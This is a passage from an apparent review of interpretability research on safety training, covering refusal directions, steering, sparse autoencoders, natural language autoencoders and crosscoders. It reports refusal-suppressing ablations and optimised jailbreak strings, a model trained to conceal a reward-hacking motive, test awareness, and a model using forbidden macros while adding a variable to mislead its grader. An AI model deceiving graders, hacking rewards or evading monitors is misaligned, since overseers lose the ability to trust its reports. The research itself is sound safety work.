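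Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a general limit on this rotation. The sine of the angle between a true eigenvector and its estimate is at most 2e/g, where e is the size of the error and g is the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. If ten eigenvalues are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap is about 0.11, so an error of 0.001 can turn an eigenvector by at most about 1 degree. With a hundred eigenvalues, the gap shrinks to about 0.01 and the limit rises to about 11 degrees. Pan and colleagues report that their spectra have long tails, so many of the smaller components probably have eigenvalues close to one another.

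The subspace that the directions span can be stable even when its axes are not. Yu and colleagues' theorem also applies to blocks of eigenvectors, and the bound then depends on the gap between the block's eigenvalues and all the others. If the example had a third component with a squared singular value of 0.2, an error of size 0.01 could tilt the plane of fictional framing and role-play by at most 2 degrees, although the axes could turn much further within that plane. A related bound covers the singular vectors of any matrix, including the one that Pan and colleagues decompose.

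A stable subspace is enough for some tests. A researcher can check what the two features do together by ablating the whole plane, because the effect is the same whichever axes describe it. Identifying each feature separately still requires the right axes, and the number of undetermined angles grows from one with two equal components to 45 with ten.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also learn substantially different latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that even when individual latents do not reappear across runs, the subspaces they span do. In artificial data with known features, the SAEs recovered the right subspaces but not the individual features. According to the paper, automatic labelling can also give plausible labels to random directions, so a plausible label does not show that a direction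 is the right one.

Additional information can sometimes determine which axes to use. If most jailbreaks use either fictional framing or role-play but not both, their activations lie along the two original axes, and a method that favours readings of zero can find those axes. If every jailbreak combined fictional framing and role-play in the same proportion, no analysis of those prompts could separate the two.

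### Even a single direction may not be unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone cannot identify even one steering direction. If a direction has no effect on the output, adding it to the steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and repeated the tests after adding random perpendicular directions. This changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they treat as negligible. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

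The second comparison is hard to interpret because two vectors that both failed to change a trait would also have similar scores. It would also be surprising if vectors more than 120 degrees apart both made a text more positive. The first result is easier to believe, because a random direction usually has little effect by itself. It also fits the evidence on refusal, where different estimation methods produced different directions that often worked equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that researchers need structural constraints as well as behavioural tests.

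### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one does not change an activation's coordinate along the other at that layer. But later layers compute new values from the whole residual stream and can mix the two. Suppose a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. The activation (2, 1) then becomes (2, 2). If a researcher ablates the first direction beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) instead, and the second coordinate ends at 1 rather than 2.

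Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect with refusal. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means direction. They then ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer studied. To find such a direction, they keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the direction by gradient descent to minimise the sum of four penalties. Three enforce their definition of a refusal direction, and the fourth penalises changes in the activation's cosine similarity with either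 direction when the other is ablated.

Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-of-means direction and of every direction already found. Several met this requirement, and ablating any of them produced far more harmful answers than ablating random directions. Directions found later in the search had a weaker effect. This could mean the model has only a limited number of independent refusal directions, or that the growing list of constraints made the search harder.

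In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily increased the share of harmful answers. Ablating four increased it more than ablating the difference-of-means direction alone, and further directions added less. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such increase. The researchers also optimised strings of text to suppress one of the new directions. These strings made the model answer 36% of harmful requests, about the same share as ablating that direction did. Prompts can therefore influence the direction, so it is not merely a product of editing activations.

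Representational independence does not guarantee that directions affect behaviour independently. Suppose a model refuses whenever its reading along either of two directions is high. Ablating one direction leaves the reading along the other unchanged, so the two are representationally independent. But the ablation stops a refusal only if the other reading is low.

Cosine similarity also depends on an activation's length. Ablating the first coordinate of (3, 4) raises the cosine similarity with the second axis from 0.8 to 1, even though the second coordinate stays 4. This effect matters little if each direction accounts for only a small part of the activation.

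### Low-variance directions can matter

The directions of highest variance, where researchers often start, can be the wrong ones to examine. The SciQ test by Li and colleagues, described earlier for OLMo-2-7B, also showed this for three Pythia models.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
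| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The models did no better than that with only the top ten directions, and removing those ten barely changed their accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that language understanding requires the whole spectrum. Their test supports a weaker conclusion, because its two conditions remove very different numbers of directions. In Pythia-2.8B, one condition removes the top fifty directions and the other removes the remaining 2,510. The top fifty are neither sufficient nor necessary for this task, but the models might need only a few hundred of the others. Keeping only fifty low-variance directions would be a useful comparison.

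Guda altered the remainder, the low-variance part of the stream, in ten instruction-tuned models. Scrambling the remainder at an early layer without changing its length left only 6% of the models' continuations unchanged. Halving its length without changing its direction left 39% unchanged. The remainder's direction therefore matters more than its length. Most of the changed continuations were still coherent.

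Any single direction in the remainder can have a tiny effect. Halving the whole remainder, which has thousands of directions, changed the next-token probabilities about as much as scrambling the roughly four directions in the leading block. A researcher who tested the remainder's directions one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

Some groups of directions in the remainder matter far more than others, but variance between prompts does not identify them. Guda tested different groups by rotating them at every step of text generation. Rotating the 33 to 51 directions that varied most between prompts made 9% of the texts incoherent or otherwise broken. Rotating the directions that varied most from one token to the next (64 in most models) broke 92%. The difference in group size is too small to explain this gap, but the second rotation may have disturbed the activations more.

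The obvious remedy is to choose directions by their effect on the output. Sarkar and Deka's causal rank does this for output in general. Wollschläger and colleagues' search does it for refusal, since its penalties don't depend on variance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) also located a small, influential region of the stream by its effect on the output in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Guda discusses.

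Choosing directions by their effect works only if the tests include prompts on which those directions matter. For example, Pan and colleagues found a small component tied to PAIR jailbreaks, which would seem unimportant in a test without such prompts. This method also doesn't identify a unique set of directions, because different directions can have the same effect.

### Combinations multiply

Testing each direction alone is enough only if the directions' combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. Otherwise, combinations need testing too, and their number grows much faster than the number of directions. Ten directions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

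Two directions interact if ablating both has a different effect from the sum of the effects of ablating each one. In the model that refuses when either of two readings is high, ablating one direction does not stop the model from refusing a request that raises both readings. Ablating both directions makes it comply. Someone who tested the directions only one at a time would conclude that neither controls refusal.

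Pan and colleagues reduced refusal both by suppressing most of the smaller components and by rewriting harmful prompts to avoid the words most relevant to the dominant component. Rewriting moved the dominant component's value towards its usual level for harmless prompts, whereas suppressing the smaller components moved it away from that level. A monitor that used only the dominant component could therefore rate the suppressed activations as especially harmful just as the model became more likely to comply.

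Researchers may need to test far fewer than all possible pairs, because most pairs may not interact. They could start by dividing a hundred directions into ten groups of ten and testing every pair of groups, which would take 45 joint ablations. Where two groups interacted, they would then test the 100 pairs of directions between them. This method could miss interactions that cancel out within a group, and pairs in the same group would need separate tests. Ablating twenty directions at once could also damage the model in ways unrelated to refusal.

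Neither Pan and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues reports testing every pair of their directions, so it is unclear how common interactions are. The steady gains in Gemma suggest that some independent directions have partly additive effects. However, the gains shrank after the fourth direction, so one could not predict the effect of a large set from single-direction results.

### When more directions are easier to interpret

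A single direction can seem simple because it hides distinctions, as Pan and colleagues suspect their probe does. In the earlier example, a probe along (0.71, 0.71) gives the same reading for fictional framing and role-play. With two directions, an auditor can tell them apart and notice if the model handles one badly. If a model uses both features, measuring it with only the blended probe doesn't make the model any simpler.

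Greater width might also make each direction easier to interpret, even though a larger model could have more directions in total. The calculation in an earlier section showed that wider models have less interference between features if the number active at once stays the same. Each direction would then give a cleaner reading.

Post-training can also make existing directions clearer without adding more. Guda compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the short questions described earlier. In all eight pairs, the leading block separated the questions better after tuning, and in every tuned model it responded only weakly to paraphrasing. The block's participation ratio did not rise systematically, and was between 3.6 and 5.0 in the tuned models. However, this was general instruction tuning rather than safety training.

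A behaviour may also have few effective controls even if many directions contribute to it, as refusal often does. Different groups of directions can have similar effects. Guda found that rotating the intermediate block had much the same effect as rotating the highest-variance part of the remainder, although the two are perpendicular and differ in shape. In both cases the text usually stayed the same for several tokens, then its content changed while it remained the same kind of text. An auditor might be able to label such groups by what they do instead of naming every direction.

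An auditor can make a model refuse, or stop it from refusing, with a single control. But to predict which requests the model will refuse, the auditor needs to know what activates that control, which could involve many directions.

### What grows with the number of directions

Most of these obstacles are already present with two directions, and only some get worse as the number rises.

| Obstacle | Arises with | Effect of more directions |
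|---|---|---|
| Other directions have the same effect on the output | One | No necessary change |
| Each direction needs a label | One | Work grows in proportion |
| Axes can rotate within a subspace | Two | Worse if singular values become more crowded |
| Later layers mix perpendicular directions | Two | Each new direction needs checking against all the others |
| Important directions have low variance | Two | Worse if the added directions have low variance |
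| Directions interact | Two | Possible pairs grow roughly as the square of the number |

If the rank of the safety-training shift rose from 10 to 100, researchers would have ten times as many directions to label and 110 times as many pairs to consider. Pan and colleagues' expectation is therefore reasonable if researchers examine every direction and every pair by hand. It is weaker if the added directions are cleaner, fall into groups with similar effects, or rarely interact. Researchers could first test these possibilities in models with few known directions, because a method that cannot separate fictional framing from role-play is unlikely to work on a hundred directions.

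## Can feature dictionaries and automatic labels cope with many directions?

Feature dictionaries and automatic labels can process millions of directions, far more than people could examine by hand, but they don't yet explain what those directions do completely or dependably. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave part of each activation unexplained and learn different latents on different training runs. Language models can also write plausible labels for directions that mean nothing. Newer methods describe a whole activation in plain language instead of labelling each direction, but the descriptions contain false details. Anthropic has used both kinds of tool to investigate particular behaviours in its production models, and its researchers check the results by other means.

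### From an activation to a few latents

An SAE's encoder gives every latent in the dictionary a score, and its decoder adds up the directions of the few latents it keeps. In their study of attention outputs, Wang and colleagues used a TopK SAE, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here x is the activation, z is the list of latent activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared length of x − x̂ small. Other SAEs penalise the total size of the latents' activations instead of fixing how many can be active.

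The table shows a tiny SAE with two coordinates and three latents, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It keeps one latent at a time, uses the same directions for scoring and reconstruction, and has no offsets.

| Activation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Reconstruction | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | (2, 0), from A | 0% |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6), from C | 0% |
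| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | (0.84, 1.12), from C | 2% |

The last activation could be the sum of two features, A and B, at equal strength. The SAE represents it with C alone and still accounts for 98% of its squared length. A good reconstruction therefore does not prove that the latents match the network's features.

Real dictionaries are far larger. A dictionary with a million latents for Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096, has over 8 billion weights, about as many as the language model itself.

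### How a language model labels latents

A million latents are too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from EleutherAI, describes an open-source system that uses language models to label them. Its developers tested it on SAEs of several sizes and types from two open models. Such systems generally work in four steps.

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where each latent is active.
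2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate a latent, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give that description and some new passages to a language model acting as a judge, which predicts where the latent will be active.
4. Score the description by comparing the predictions with the recorded activations.

The judge may predict whether a passage activates the latent (detection) or how strongly each token activates it (simulation). Another test changes the latent's activation and checks whether the output changes as the label would suggest. Shi and colleagues note that these tests support claims of different strength, because the network may not use a feature even if words describe it well.

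A detection score depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Suppose a latent is active only on contracts, but its label is "legal text". If the test has 50 contracts and 50 random passages, one of which is a court ruling, a judge using the label gets 99 out of 100 right. If the other 50 passages are all court rulings, the judge gets only 50 right, no better than guessing. Labels for safety-related latents need similarly close comparisons, such as requests for dangerous instructions alongside novels that mention the same danger.

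A label can also score highly yet give many false alarms when its latent is rarely active. For example, a latent might be active on one token in 10,000, and its label might fit all of those tokens and 1% of the others. The label would be 99.5% accurate on a balanced test. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would fit the 100 tokens that activate the latent and about 10,000 that do not.

Labels based on inputs can miss what a direction does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron promotes the word "John" in answers about the password cracker John the Ripper and in answers about the writer of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. Labels for SAE latents also have this weakness if they are based only on the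 text that activates the latents.

### Latents that never activate

Many latents in a large dictionary may be dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never being active over 10 million tokens. When they trained a million-latent SAE on attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the latents were dead, which wasted about 7 billion weights.

Dead latents are more common where activations have a low effective rank. Wang and colleagues compared dead latents and effective rank in LlamaScope, a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs for the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two layers had many dead latents, and these outputs also had the lowest entropy ranks.

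Competition between latents could explain the link. Suppose activations vary equally along 60% of the dimensions and not at all along the rest. A random direction then has about 60% of its squared length inside the active subspace, so its scores are about √0.6, or 0.77, times as large as those of a direction wholly inside it. Latents that training has already moved into the subspace would therefore score about 1.3 times as high as those still pointing in random directions. Since only the top k scores count, the randomly oriented latents might never be selected, in which case they would get no training signal from the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues consider competition a possible cause but leave the question open.

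Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts every latent inside the subspace. They compute the singular vectors of a sample of activations and keep the leading ones. They then give each latent a random direction, remove the part outside the span of those vectors, and train the SAE as usual. With 32,768 latents, this left almost none dead.

At a million latents, the new starting point gave better reconstruction than an older remedy, an extra training penalty on inactive latents, but more latents died. To bring the share of dead latents below 1%, Wang and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, to SparseAdam. Standard optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, which can go on moving a latent after it has become inactive. SparseAdam avoids this by updating only weights with a nonzero gradient.

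More live latents do not necessarily make a better dictionary. The latents that the older remedy revived contributed little to reconstruction. The new starting point also helps only slightly where activations nearly fill the space, as they usually do in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues expect it to help with the residual streams of some narrow datasets, so it could matter more for safety training. A dataset containing only jailbreak prompts might be narrow enough to benefit.

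### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a dictionary without dead latents leaves some of each activation unexplained. Researchers can replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the language model performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling laws, and newer SAEs may do better. It covers one SAE at one layer, and inserting SAEs at several layers could reduce performance further.

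A common way of reporting the error makes it look small. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 when a layer's activations are set to zero, and 2.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. By this measure, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. Bushnaq points out, however, that an increase of 0.5 is much more serious for a model with a low loss than for one with a high loss.

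The missing part could include a direction that matters for safety. If that direction has 0.1% of the variance, an SAE that explains 90% of the variance could omit it and lose only 0.1 percentage points. Pan and colleagues' component for PAIR jailbreaks was small but important. An auditor can check for such a loss by running the model on the reconstructions alone. If the model then stops refusing a type of request, the dictionary has lost something those refusals depend on.

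### Different runs, different latents

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, described in the previous section, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds agree more on subspaces than on individual latents. For example, one run might place three latents in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, while another places them at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. No latent from the first run reappears in the second, but both sets span the same plane.

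A latent's label from one training run therefore may not apply in another, even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Auditors can train several dictionaries and give more weight to latents that recur.

A good evaluation score is evidence that training found something only if a random control scores clearly lower. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, a guide to this area of research, lists a critique titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

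### Do dictionaries help with safety tasks?

These weaknesses matter more because in 2025 SAEs often did no better than simpler tools in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had failed to beat simple linear probes on safety-relevant tasks, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader change at DeepMind, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on specific safety problems with measurable results.

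The comparison with probes does not settle whether SAEs are useful. Researchers can use a probe only to find a property they have already chosen, but an SAE might reveal one they did not expect. In a fairer test, researchers would try to discover a hidden property.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its makers had trained it on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably improve the agent's success rate. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive that connected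 them.

The SAE's training data could explain the poor result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAE on generic text, whereas auditors in an earlier study succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents. SAEs may therefore work when their training data contains the relevant concept often enough. But an auditor often won't know which data caused a problem, or may not have that data.

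Anthropic researchers have continued to develop dictionaries. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. The May issue reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer behaviour, which could help researchers find the few latents worth testing in a large dictionary. Neither result directly addresses the 2025 comparison with probes.

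Other researchers argue that dictionaries may be unnecessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one image model were interpretable, but changes to the architecture made 99–100% of them easy to interpret.

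Using neurons instead of dictionary features would avoid reconstruction error and seed dependence, because neurons are parts of the network itself. It would not reduce the labelling much, since even an 8-billion-parameter model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the image-model result may not carry over to language models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its aims. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team used to try to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think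 and generalise.

A rise in rank would matter less for explaining one incident than for showing that a model has no hidden failures. An investigator can explain an incident using only the directions involved in it, however many others the model has, but would still have to account for those others to rule out hidden failures.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short passages of text instead of listing latents. It consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them in two stages.

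1. They fine-tuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of the text that had produced each activation. Without this stage, the verbaliser wrote nonsense.
2. They used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while training the reconstructor to make better use of those descriptions.

The first stage explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the second raised this to 60–80%. The main objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

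They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the usual rhyme, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

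NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. For example, one description wrongly stated that a passage on Korean history mentioned a particular historical source. Claims about general themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and the error rate of those claims is unknown.

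Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the audit of the model with a hidden motive, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped, but most audits still failed. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA for a later layer revealed particular habits but not the motive behind them.

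NLAs could help with many directions because nobody has to label each one. But a short description cannot list a hundred directions separately, and an NLA that explains 60–80% of the variance can omit small directions, just as an SAE can. NLAs also do not show how representations are arranged, so they cannot show how many directions safety training added.

Compute is another limit. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Running an SAE or a linear probe on every token takes much less compute. Training an NLA is also slow. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 graphics processors.

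Other methods answer narrower questions. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned models with its data and found that rewording a question could change evaluation scores by up to ten percentage points either way. The models also gave confident but invented answers, and the question can influence what they invent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages the effects of small changes in the activations over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. The lens could miss a concept that affects behaviour but that the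 model is not ready to put into words.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers studying safety training need to know what it changed, which could be much less than everything the model represents. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation but two directions, one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If a latent's direction has almost no length in the original model, the latent appears to be new. Researchers can then label only the latents that differ between the two models.

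The sparsity penalty used to train a crosscoder can make an existing feature look as if fine-tuning created it. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.15 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. For each model, the crosscoder reconstructs the true strength s as the value u that minimises (s − u)² + 0.4u, where the second term is the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. The minimum is at u = s − 0.2, or at zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a strength of 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and zero in the original, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

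Limiting the number of active latents, as a TopK SAE does, avoids this particular penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* examines errors of this kind and found several refusal-related features. These errors matter for Pan and colleagues' conjecture because a count of supposedly new latents could rise even if safety training had only strengthened existing directions.

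Training a separate SAE for each model would be worse, because the random seed alone can change the latents. A useful control is to train two SAEs on the same model from different seeds. Differences between the original and fine-tuned models mean little unless they are larger than the differences between these two SAEs. Interventions can also test what a latent represents. If a latent is supposed to represent a learned tendency to refuse, adding its direction to the original model's activations should produce refusals.

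An auditor could use an NLA to compare, in words, a model's activations on the same prompt before and after safety training. One NLA may be enough for both versions, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA trained on one version of a model seemed to work well on others, although they did not study this carefully. The verbaliser samples its words at random and can describe one activation in several ways, so the auditor would need several descriptions for each version.

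### Test awareness in Claude

The best-documented use of these tools on production models is in studying their awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its results are weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. To address this, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this work as its motivating example.

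Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had an NLA describe the activation at each one instead of selecting a set of features. A language model then judged whether any description referred to a test. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

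The researchers used 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. In ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model was aware of being tested, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate was 4% in Anthropic's own coding sessions, but both of the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

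These rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they don't measure the probability that the model believes it is in a test. If every token had the same independent chance of a positive description, a rate of 26% with 50 tokens would correspond to 0.6% per token, and sampling 200 tokens would raise the rate to 70%. Random sampling can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned suspecting a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion.

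Interventions support the comparison between conditions. The researchers made a steering vector from the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a similar prompt that did not. Adding the vector increased the NLA's measure of awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the measure. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

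### Tracing other unwanted behaviour

Researchers have needed far fewer descriptions or features to investigate individual incidents. In one test of Opus 4.6, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and they showed signs of deception only at the token where it gave the number. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output, supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. SAEs were useful here because the researchers already had a specific hypothesis to check. But a gradient estimate is weaker evidence than changing the features and observing the result.

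Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with an answer in a different language, and searched the NLA descriptions for language names. The language of the eventual answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and other foreign languages almost never appeared. In the Russian example, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

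The evidence is less direct for Claude Mythos Preview. During a training task that prohibited macros, the model used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its script. NLA descriptions suggested that it intended to mislead the grader, although it wrote nothing about this. The researchers did not report an intervention on that transcript, but they tested similar reasoning in Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice, and the behaviour did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.
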